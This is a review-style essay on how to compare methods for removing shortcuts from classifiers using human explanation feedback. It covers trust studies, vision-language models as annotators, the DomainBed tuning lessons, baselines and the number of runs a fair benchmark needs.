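A person who fixes one prediction at a time may not notice what the change does to the others. Wu and colleagues studied this with sentiment classifiers that let users add or remove words and phrases as features. In one experiment, 100 crowd workers decided whether to include particular phrases. They saw how each choice would change the model's F1, but they relied more on their existing beliefs about the words. In the other experiment, 25 machine learning practitioners edited a random forest over many rounds.

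On average, the practitioners did not improve their models. Performance fluctuated even for those who finished with a better one. The researchers then simulated similar decisions with several datasets, learning algorithms and amounts of training data, and again found no significant gain on test data. In the few cases where editing helped, the model started out poor and stayed uncompetitive. An earlier study that they discuss found a benefit from feature selection, but its models had at most 50 training documents, while Smith-Renner and colleagues' weak model had 16.

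This seems to conflict with the steady gains that Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers made on the newsgroup classifier, but those gains were measured on web pages from outside the newsgroups. Wu and colleagues split a single dataset into training, development and test parts, so removing a shortcut would not have improved their test results. Their results still suggest that in projects without a clear shortcut, people may simply replace the model's judgement with their own.

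### Does giving feedback lower trust?

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 crowd workers a system that appeared to find faces in photographs. One group corrected the boxes the system drew and believed it would learn from the corrections. The other group only said whether each result was right. Over three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. The difference between the groups accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

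The researchers suggest that correcting mistakes makes them easier to remember. However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about explanation feedback, because the system used a fixed set of prepared results and never learned, and a box around a face gives an answer rather than the reason for it.

The same team came closer in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), which reports three experiments. The first combined some of the 2020 data with two new groups to separate the effect of correcting boxes from that of believing that the system learns. Neither significantly affected trust among the 107 participants, although the paper's abstract says that feedback lowered it. In the other two, 144 crowd workers and 94 students checked a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants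 gave explanation feedback by editing the list of five words behind each prediction, but this did not measurably change their trust either.

| Experiment | What people corrected | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | labels or words | higher than with no feedback |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | words, without seeing an explanation | lower than with neither feedback nor explanation |
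| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | boxes around faces | lower |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, images | boxes around faces | no significant effect |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, text | words in the explanation | no significant effect |

The timing of the questions may explain some of the conflict. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked about trust after telling people that the model would now use their feedback, but before showing any results. Of those who had named words for the weak model, 76% expected it to improve, so their answers may partly reflect hope. Honeycutt and colleagues asked after people had watched the system make mistakes for three rounds. They explain the difference between their image and text results by saying that a missed face is plainly an error, while the choice of the five best words is partly a matter of opinion. They acknowledge that they did not vary this directly,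 and that the text system also gave more explanation.

Explanations themselves can also change trust, and a developer should want lower trust in a bad model. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, 81% of the people who saw a weak model's explanations said the model was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't see them. In Ghai and colleagues' study, people who saw explanations rated their trust at 2.42 out of 5 for a model with about 64% accuracy and 2.99 for one with about 80% accuracy.

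None of these experiments measured trust in a model that had learned from explanation feedback, so they can't show which technique preserves trust best. In the text experiments, participants in every group thought the classifier had become more accurate, although its accuracy was 80% throughout. This is a problem for any technique that works in rounds, because people who wrongly think the model has improved may stop correcting it too early.

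### A vision-language model in place of the person

Experts' time is expensive, and Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, ask them only for a short description of each class. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, turns the descriptions into masks for a small image classifier:

1. An explainer computes the classifier's attribution map for a training image, and a clustering program divides the image into regions around the areas with high scores.
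2. The vision-language model receives the image, the regions, the correct label and the expert's description, and argues for or against the relevance of each region.
3. A second call to a language model converts each argument into a yes-or-no verdict.
4. The rejected regions become the mask, and the developers retrain the classifier with RRR.

One test used knee X-rays, some with hospital tags. In the training data, the tags appeared on half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The program selected the 256 images the classifier was most certain about, on the theory that shortcuts make a classifier confident. Of these, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection. The table shows results for three vision-language models, with standard deviations over seven runs.

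| Model | Correct verdicts | Gain in worst-group accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 |

More accurate verdicts went with larger gains, but even verdicts that were wrong more often than right helped. Koebler and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if a rejected region contained part of a tag, so the percentages do not measure how many tags the model missed. When a general segmentation program drew the regions, GPT-4o's verdicts were just as accurate, but the gain fell to 11 points because the regions often joined the tag to the knee.

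Eighteen people with a background in data science agreed with 88% of the model's choices of irrelevant regions. Koebler and colleagues report only this rate, not where the people or the model went wrong, so it doesn't establish that the model makes the same mistakes as people. The participants were familiar with medical images but were not necessarily doctors, so they and the model could share a mistake that a radiologist would catch.

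People and the vision-language model probably make different mistakes. Ghai and colleagues' participants usually commented on one feature and ignored the rest, while the model accepts or rejects every region. On photographs of skin, it rejected everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned. On the knees, it could not identify which part of the joint mattered, so it rejected only the tags. Its errors may also be more consistent. When ten people judge the same word, a vote can cancel individual mistakes, but a model that misinterprets a description is likely to do so on every image. To test this, researchers would need to collect masks from experts and from the model for the same images, compare the errors, and train a classifier on each set.

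### How human error could change the ranking

Neither of the 2026 studies compares techniques. Honeycutt and colleagues' systems never learned, and Koebler and colleagues used RRR throughout. An older experiment by Das and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues describe, did compare several algorithms that learn from people's judgements about which words indicate which class. The feedback improved the models when a program supplied ideal judgements, but the gains were smaller when ordinary users supplied them, and some of the algorithms then did worse than algorithms that ignored the feedback. A ranking of techniques based on ideal feedback may therefore not hold when the feedback comes from real people.

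The two-feature model from earlier shows one way this can happen. Suppose people mark the shortcut x₂ in a share *m* of the training examples but mistakenly mark the valid feature x₁ in a share *e*. The penalty is then λ(m·w₂² + e·w₁²), and solving the equations as before shows that test accuracy reaches 90% only if:

λ(0.8m − e) > 0.36

If the developers instead make *c* counterexamples for each mark, randomising whatever the person marked, the condition is:

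c(0.8m − e) > 0.2

| Shortcut marked | Valid feature marked by mistake | λ must exceed | Copies needed per mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.45 | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 40% | no value works | no number works |

Both techniques break down when there are 80% as many mistaken marks as correct ones. Below that level, mistakes change the settings each technique needs. A researcher who tuned both on perfect marks might choose λ = 0.5 for the penalty and one copy for the counterexamples, and both would reach 90%. If real users then missed half of the shortcuts, the penalty would drop to 50% while the counterexamples stayed at 90%.

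With other kinds of mistake, the penalty works better than counterexamples. On the clothing images, for example, outlining only half of a shortcut lowered accuracy far more with counterexamples than with RRR.

The techniques also differ in how they handle the parts a user leaves unmarked. RRR ignores those parts, so a user who comments on one feature and stops has given weak but usable feedback. Alignment and the simplified HINT treat everything outside the marked region as irrelevant. If a radiologist outlines the most obvious patch of pneumonia and leaves out two fainter ones, these techniques train the network to ignore the fainter patches.

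With FIND and SHIFT, a single judgement about an internal feature affects every prediction that uses it, so a mistake does more damage. But people have far fewer judgements to make, so several people can check each one. The ClArC methods only need people to say whether an image contains the artefact, which leaves less room for error than drawing an outline, provided that someone has already recognised the artefact as a shortcut.

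## What a fair comparison must hold fixed, and what stands in the way

A fair comparison would change only the technique. This is hard because the choice of technique often determines what people must supply, which explainer the training uses and which networks can be used. Friedrich and colleagues split the feedback loop into four steps: selecting examples, explaining predictions, obtaining feedback and revising the model. Ideally, researchers would vary one step at a time. In that benchmark, all six techniques used the same random selection, but RRR and the simplified HINT differed in their explainers, their masks and how they revised the model, any of which could have caused the gap between them.

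### What equal tuning did to another field

Researchers in domain generalization had a similar problem. They train a network on data from several sources, called domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on a domain it has never seen, such as sketches. Every year they published new methods with reported gains over ordinary training. To check these gains, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a shared test system called DomainBed and compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets.

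The researchers tried 20 random settings for each method on each test domain. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total. Because they repeated the search for settings as well as the training, their margins of error reflect luck in tuning.

They also compared three rules for picking the best of the 20 settings. The table gives accuracy in percent. The coloured digits come from Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain.

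| Data used to pick the settings | All datasets: ordinary training | All datasets: best specialised method | Coloured digits: ordinary training | Coloured digits: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains as training | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule tested. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached the same conclusion in the published version, which covers 14 algorithms.

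Ordinary training also scored 0.8 to 2.0 points above the best earlier results on four datasets. The researchers attribute this to tuning, a larger network, random alterations to the training images and, on one dataset, more training data. They point out that some of the older methods might outperform ordinary training again with the same improvements.

Of the seven datasets, the coloured digits are the closest to the problem of removing a shortcut, and on them the rule for picking settings mattered more than the method. IRM led by 11.7 points when the researchers picked settings on the test domain but trailed by 0.2 when they used the training domains. A comparison with equal budgets can therefore still miss a real gain if the selection rule passes over the settings that produce it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes such failures to the shortcut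 in the validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

Later work has weakened the claim that nothing beats ordinary training. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes two approaches that beat it, combining the predictions of several networks and averaging their weights, but they require training many networks (18 in its experiments). *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an accuracy of 86.4% for a method called SAGM on PACS, the dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and 83.8% for ordinary training. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 85.7% on PACS with ordinary training, and against that baseline SAGM's lead would shrink from 2.6 points to 0.7.

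Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for networks that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains under fair conditions. Their main results are more favourable to the methods than this conclusion suggests. One method, MOOSA, beat ordinary training in all ten averages they report for training on several domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points.

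Their clearest result is that rankings depend on the task. A method called MBCD came first at recognising actions from video and sound in one dataset, 5.1 points above ordinary training, but last at diagnosing motor faults, 0.8 points below it. Testing on only one of these tasks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Tuning effort and the choice of λ

The same budget of 20 trials would suit explanation feedback, but the range of settings tried matters as much as the number of trials. In Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark, the best values of λ ran from 0.1 to 1,000,000. If 20 trials cover that range in equal ratios, each value is about 2.3 times the one before, which is close enough to find a workable λ for most techniques. For a technique with four weights, such as the combination of all four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues tested, 20 trials cover barely two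 values of each weight. Equal trials therefore favour simple techniques. That seems right for a practical comparison, since a real team would face the same difficulty, but it is a weaker test of what a complex technique could achieve.

Deciding which data to use for choosing λ is harder, because validation data that contain the shortcut lead to a poor choice and a real project may have no other data. A reasonable compromise is to give every technique the same small set of shifted examples, separate from the test set, and to also report results without those examples.

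If the set used to choose settings is small, the choice between settings with similar accuracy will often come down to chance. With 100 images and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 4 points. Repeating the search, as in DomainBed, shows how much this affects the results.

Teams with no shifted examples could cover the marked region in ordinary validation images and count how many predictions change. If covering a hospital tag changes the diagnosis, λ is still too low. This test is biased too, in favor of counterexamples, because that technique trains the network on very similar images. Covering the region differently from how any of the techniques did in training would help, such as with a blur if the counterexamples used random pixels.

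### Giving every technique the same knowledge

The 15 text studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed used eight forms of feedback, from corrected labels to rules. In one study, people could explain that "dumb" directly before a hateful word should raise the scores of both words and of their combination. A mask can mark the two words but can't show that their order matters. If a technique that learns from such rules beats one that learns from masks, the extra information in the rules may be the reason.

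For images, researchers can start from the same knowledge by asking radiologists to outline both the hospital tag and the relevant part of the lung on the same scans. RRR and counterexamples would receive the outline of the tag, HINT the outline of the lung, and the ClArC methods a yes-or-no label for whether a tag is present. The radiologists would have to draw the outlines because nobody can recover an outline from a yes-or-no label. HINT would still receive more medical knowledge than the others, so its results need a separate comparison with another technique that uses the lung outlines, such as Alignment.

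Judgements about internal features are harder to reuse across networks than masks are. One set of masks serves every network because each mask belongs to an image, whereas features are specific to one trained network and change with the seed. FIND needed 300 answers from crowd workers for a network with 30 features. At that rate, a study with 16 seeds, four tasks and three architectures would need 57,600 answers for its 192 networks. Researchers could replace most of these answers with a fixed written rule, such as rejecting every feature whose main phrases contain a gendered word, and have people check a sample. The results would then depend on the quality of the rule as well as the technique.

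The choice of which examples get explanations also has to stay the same. Joshi and colleagues tried five ways of choosing which half of the training reviews got rationales, with the same explainer and loss each time. Accuracy on the long film reviews ranged from 76.7% to 93.7%. The lowest figure had a standard deviation of 19 points over three seeds, so the true range may be much narrower, but it could easily still be wider than the differences between techniques.

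### Counting hours instead of masks

Fifty outlines and 50 yes-or-no answers take very different amounts of time, so a comparison should give each technique the same number of annotation hours. At the speeds Joshi and colleagues measured, ten hours would yield about 326 rationales for short reviews or 256 labels. Those speeds came from crowd workers with one kind of text, so a new study would have to time its own annotators on its own tasks.

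Comparing techniques at a single budget isn't enough, because the gap between them, and even their order, can change as the budget grows. In the comparison of feature editing with retraining on group labels, feature editing's lead mostly vanished between 25 and 200 labels per group. Reporting results at, for example, two, ten and 50 hours would show where such changes happen. This needs no extra annotation, since the first two and ten hours are part of the 50.

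Most studies don't count the time it takes to find the shortcut. This favours ClArC and the group methods, which need to know the shortcut in advance, over FIND and SHIFT. If a radiologist needs three hours to notice the hospital tags, a fair comparison would count those three hours for every technique that needs to know about the tags.

### The starting network

Networks with different architectures should have the same pretraining. Otherwise a study can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of pretraining, as happened with Dembinsky and colleagues' ResNet18 and transformer.

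Pretraining can also affect how much a technique can improve results. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of roughly 2 to 4 points for its method on three DomainBed datasets, with the pretrained layers frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network, the method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. They tested this only with photographs as the unseen domain, which the pretrained network already handled well, so the method might still help on sketches. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), a survey of models that link images with text, reports that small add-on modules did slightly better than retraining the network on datasets the pretrained model already handled well, while retraining did much better on hard ones.

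The simplest control is to train one network without feedback and then correct a separate copy with each technique, as Delzer and Bender did. This matches practice, but it disadvantages techniques such as RBR, which could not repair a finished network. A study should therefore state whether it is about correcting a trained network or using feedback from the start of training, or test both.

### Scores and shortcuts

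A study should score explanations with an explainer that none of the techniques used in training. Even then, the result depends on what the researchers chose to optimise. When Dembinsky and colleagues repeated their analysis with λ chosen for reliance on the object, plausibility or faithfulness instead of accuracy, the objective that looked most successful could change. Researchers should name their main measure before they see any results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their own technique.

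Tests of behaviour don't rely on the explainer, but they need careful construction. If researchers delete a shoe from a picture, the shoe-shaped hole still shows what was there. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this in one of their objectives by covering the object with a circle large enough to hide its outline.

Testing one shortcut at one strength is not enough, because their objectives ranked clearly only when the shortcut was strong and a mask could isolate it. Even a reasonable minimum would require five versions of every task: one shortcut that a mask can isolate and one that it can't, each at two strengths, plus a version with no shortcut to check for harm.

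### Three baselines

The baseline should be a network trained without feedback, and it should get the same 20 trials as every other method. DomainBed shows how much a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage.

The second baseline is meaningless feedback, which is needed to test whether the human feedback contributed anything. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied techniques that use human attention maps to train networks to answer questions about photographs, and found that random maps brought similar improvements. They concluded that the gains came from a general regularization effect that reduced overfitting. A simpler form of regularization that needed no annotation did nearly as well as the best methods.

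Realistic but meaningless feedback is hard to make. Swapping masks between images keeps their size and shape realistic, but on the decoy digits, where the square appears in one of four corners, a swapped mask would still cover the correct corner a quarter of the time. Researchers should instead place the masks at random, excluding the true location. They should also keep the λ that suited the real masks, so that only the content of the feedback changes.

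In the third baseline, annotators spend the same number of hours labelling new examples, and its strength depends on where those examples come from. Examples from the training conditions also contain the shortcut, and labelling more of them can hardly help if the shortcut always matches the label. Labelling examples from the new conditions makes a much stronger baseline. A hospital that can spend ten hours labelling scans from a second site could retrain its model's last layer on them and might not need explanation feedback. A practical comparison should include both versions, because teams differ in which examples they can get.

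### How many runs it takes

Suppose two techniques truly differ by 3 points, and repeated runs of each vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The usual formula for the number of runs per technique is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With both quantities at 3 points, n is about 16. A study with three seeds would detect the same difference less than a quarter of the time.

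The number rises steeply with the variation between runs. It is 63 at a standard deviation of 6 points, and it would be roughly 700 on the coloured graphs that Younesian and colleagues used, where the standard deviation was about 20 points. Counting the runs that overcame the shortcut would be more practical there than comparing averages.

Six techniques, four tasks and three architectures make 72 combinations. With 16 seeds each, they require 1,152 final runs. Tuning each combination with 20 trials adds 1,440 runs, for a total of 2,592. A strict correction for comparing all 15 pairs of techniques would raise the seeds per combination from 16 to about 29, and the final runs to 2,088.

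More seeds don't remove luck in tuning, because all 16 runs of a combination share the λ that a single search found. Repeating the search three times per combination, as DomainBed does, would take 4,320 tuning runs instead of 1,440.

These numbers are large but manageable for one research group. On the digits, the six techniques in Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark took 451 seconds per run on average, so 2,592 runs would occupy one graphics card for about two weeks. If each run took two hours, eight cards would need 27 days. Based on their description of their experiments, Dembinsky and colleagues appear to have trained about 2,200 networks, not counting the combined objective, all for one clothing task with two architectures. They used these runs to test different shortcut types, strengths and values of λ, with five seeds for each setting. With a similar amount of computing, they could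 have covered more tasks by testing fewer shortcuts.

The human work takes less time than one might expect if the feedback consists of masks. Making 500 masks for each of four tasks, at 110 seconds per mask, takes about 61 hours, and every run can reuse the masks.

### A smaller study of whether rankings change

A team can test whether the best technique depends on the task or the architecture without running the full grid. If technique A beats B by 3 points on one task and loses by 3 on another, its lead changes by 6 points. This change is larger than either gap, which makes up for the extra noise in comparing four averages instead of two. With one architecture, eight seeds per combination of technique and task are enough to detect it.

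Such a study could compare counterexamples, RRR and RR-ClArC. These act on the data, the explanation and a direction inside the network, respectively, and all three can be used with both convolutional networks and transformers. The tasks could be classifying chest X-rays with hospital tags and birds on misleading backgrounds, with a few exceptions to each shortcut so that RR-ClArC can find its direction. The convolutional network and the transformer would have the same pretraining. The table compares what this study would require with what the full grid would require, if both include the baselines and use one kind of extra label.

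| | Full grid | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques × tasks × architectures | 6 × 4 × 3 | 3 × 2 × 2 |
| Seeds per combination | 16 | 8 |
| Final runs with real feedback | 1,152 | 96 |
| Final runs with meaningless feedback | 1,152 | 96 |
| Final runs without feedback | 192 | 32 |
| Final runs with extra labels | 192 | 32 |
| Tuning runs | 1,680 | 320 |
| Total | 4,368 | 576 |

(The runs with meaningless feedback and with extra labels reuse settings from the other runs, so they need no tuning of their own.)

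With results averaged over both architectures, the smaller study could detect a change of about 4.2 points in one technique's lead over another between tasks, or 5.2 points after a strict correction for its six main tests. The same limits apply to a change between architectures, with results averaged over tasks. The study would often miss the change when a technique wins by 3 points on one task and ties on the other, but this matters less because a team that always used that technique would lose nothing. The study is also too small to show whether the task's effect on the lead depends on the architecture, unless the difference is above 8 points.

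Two refinements require no extra computation. Researchers can split the 20 tuning trials into two independent searches of ten and give four seeds to each, which would reveal large differences due to tuning. They can also start every technique from the same eight uncorrected networks. If the techniques' results then have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs about half as many seeds for the same precision.

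If a comparison used only two tasks and the techniques ranked differently on them, it would show that rankings can change between tasks, but not why. Finding the same ranking on both would be even weaker evidence, since the ranking might differ on two other tasks.

### Empty cells, hidden shortcuts and people

Some combinations of technique and architecture will stay untested whatever the budget, because not every technique can run on every architecture. These gaps distort averages. Suppose every technique scores 80% on a convolutional network and 90% on a transformer. RRR would average 85% and RRR-G, which can run only on the convolutional network, would average 80%, although the two are equally good where both can run. Researchers should compare techniques only on the architectures they share. If they adapt RRR-G for a transformer, they should treat the result as a new technique.

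Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in natural data. After finding the dark corners in the skin photographs, Friedrich and colleagues left that dataset out of their later tests. Planted shortcuts are known in advance but may be unrealistically easy. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, notes that most specialised methods beat ordinary training on toy problems such as coloured digits, in contrast to DomainBed's findings on realistic problems.

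A study could use both kinds of data. It could plant shortcuts in real X-rays to test whether a technique removes a known fault, and use scans from a second hospital to test whether the network has become more useful, even if no one can say which shortcuts it has stopped using.

User studies are harder to repeat than training runs. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that the interface, question wording, choice of participants and their pay all affect the outcome. They recommend safeguards such as requiring qualifications, training participants, giving each question to several people and including a few obvious questions to test attention.

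The most useful step would be to collect feedback once and publish it in full, with the time each person took and the screens they saw. Other researchers could then apply any technique to the same mistakes. Recorded feedback works for only one round, though, because after the first correction the network produces new explanations that nobody has commented on. A live study could cover the later rounds and remain feasible if it were limited to the two or three best techniques.

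The research groups that would have to cooperate also have little contact. Researchers who debug text classifiers have relied heavily on 20 Newsgroups, while those who correct image classifiers often use decoy digits. Researchers who work with group labels report worst-group accuracy, which studies of explanation losses often omit. DomainBed's first release includes Group DRO, but none of its nine algorithms uses human feedback on explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add that machine learning researchers rarely adopt methods from human-computer interaction, the field with the most experience in user studies.

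### One benchmark for everyone?

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested a standard setup or benchmark in 2021. DomainBed is the best argument for one. It exposed weak baselines, and researchers still use it. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, follows its data splits, search procedure and rule for choosing a model. With a shared benchmark, researchers need to run only their own new technique, which saves a lot of computation when a full grid takes thousands of runs.

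DomainBed also shows that papers can adopt a standard benchmark but use only part of it. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization* and *High-Rate Mixout* use the same five of its seven datasets. The omitted datasets include the coloured digits, the only one with a planted shortcut. Results can also differ under a shared protocol, as they do for the PACS baselines, which are nearly two points apart.

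The greater risk is that researchers design techniques to suit the benchmark. Decoy digits have been a common test for years, but CDEP gained almost as much on them from meaningless masks as from correct ones. Researchers who relied on the digits alone would have counted CDEP as a success. SAEBench took a score from SHIFT, and that score became part of a standard test before an audit found that better autoencoders could score worse on it.

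Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether their own datasets are realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label some. They suggest more realistic tasks, such as those using medical images from different hospitals.

There is therefore a stronger case for a standard procedure than for a standard dataset. Researchers could agree on the tuning budget, the baselines, the number of seeds and how to count human hours, and apply these to whatever data they have. For direct competition, organisers could plant a shortcut without revealing it, give each team the same number of annotator hours, and run the final test themselves. They would have to change the shortcut every round, since a team that knew it could tune for it. Each round would also need new human feedback, which would make such a benchmark much more expensive to maintain than DomainBed.
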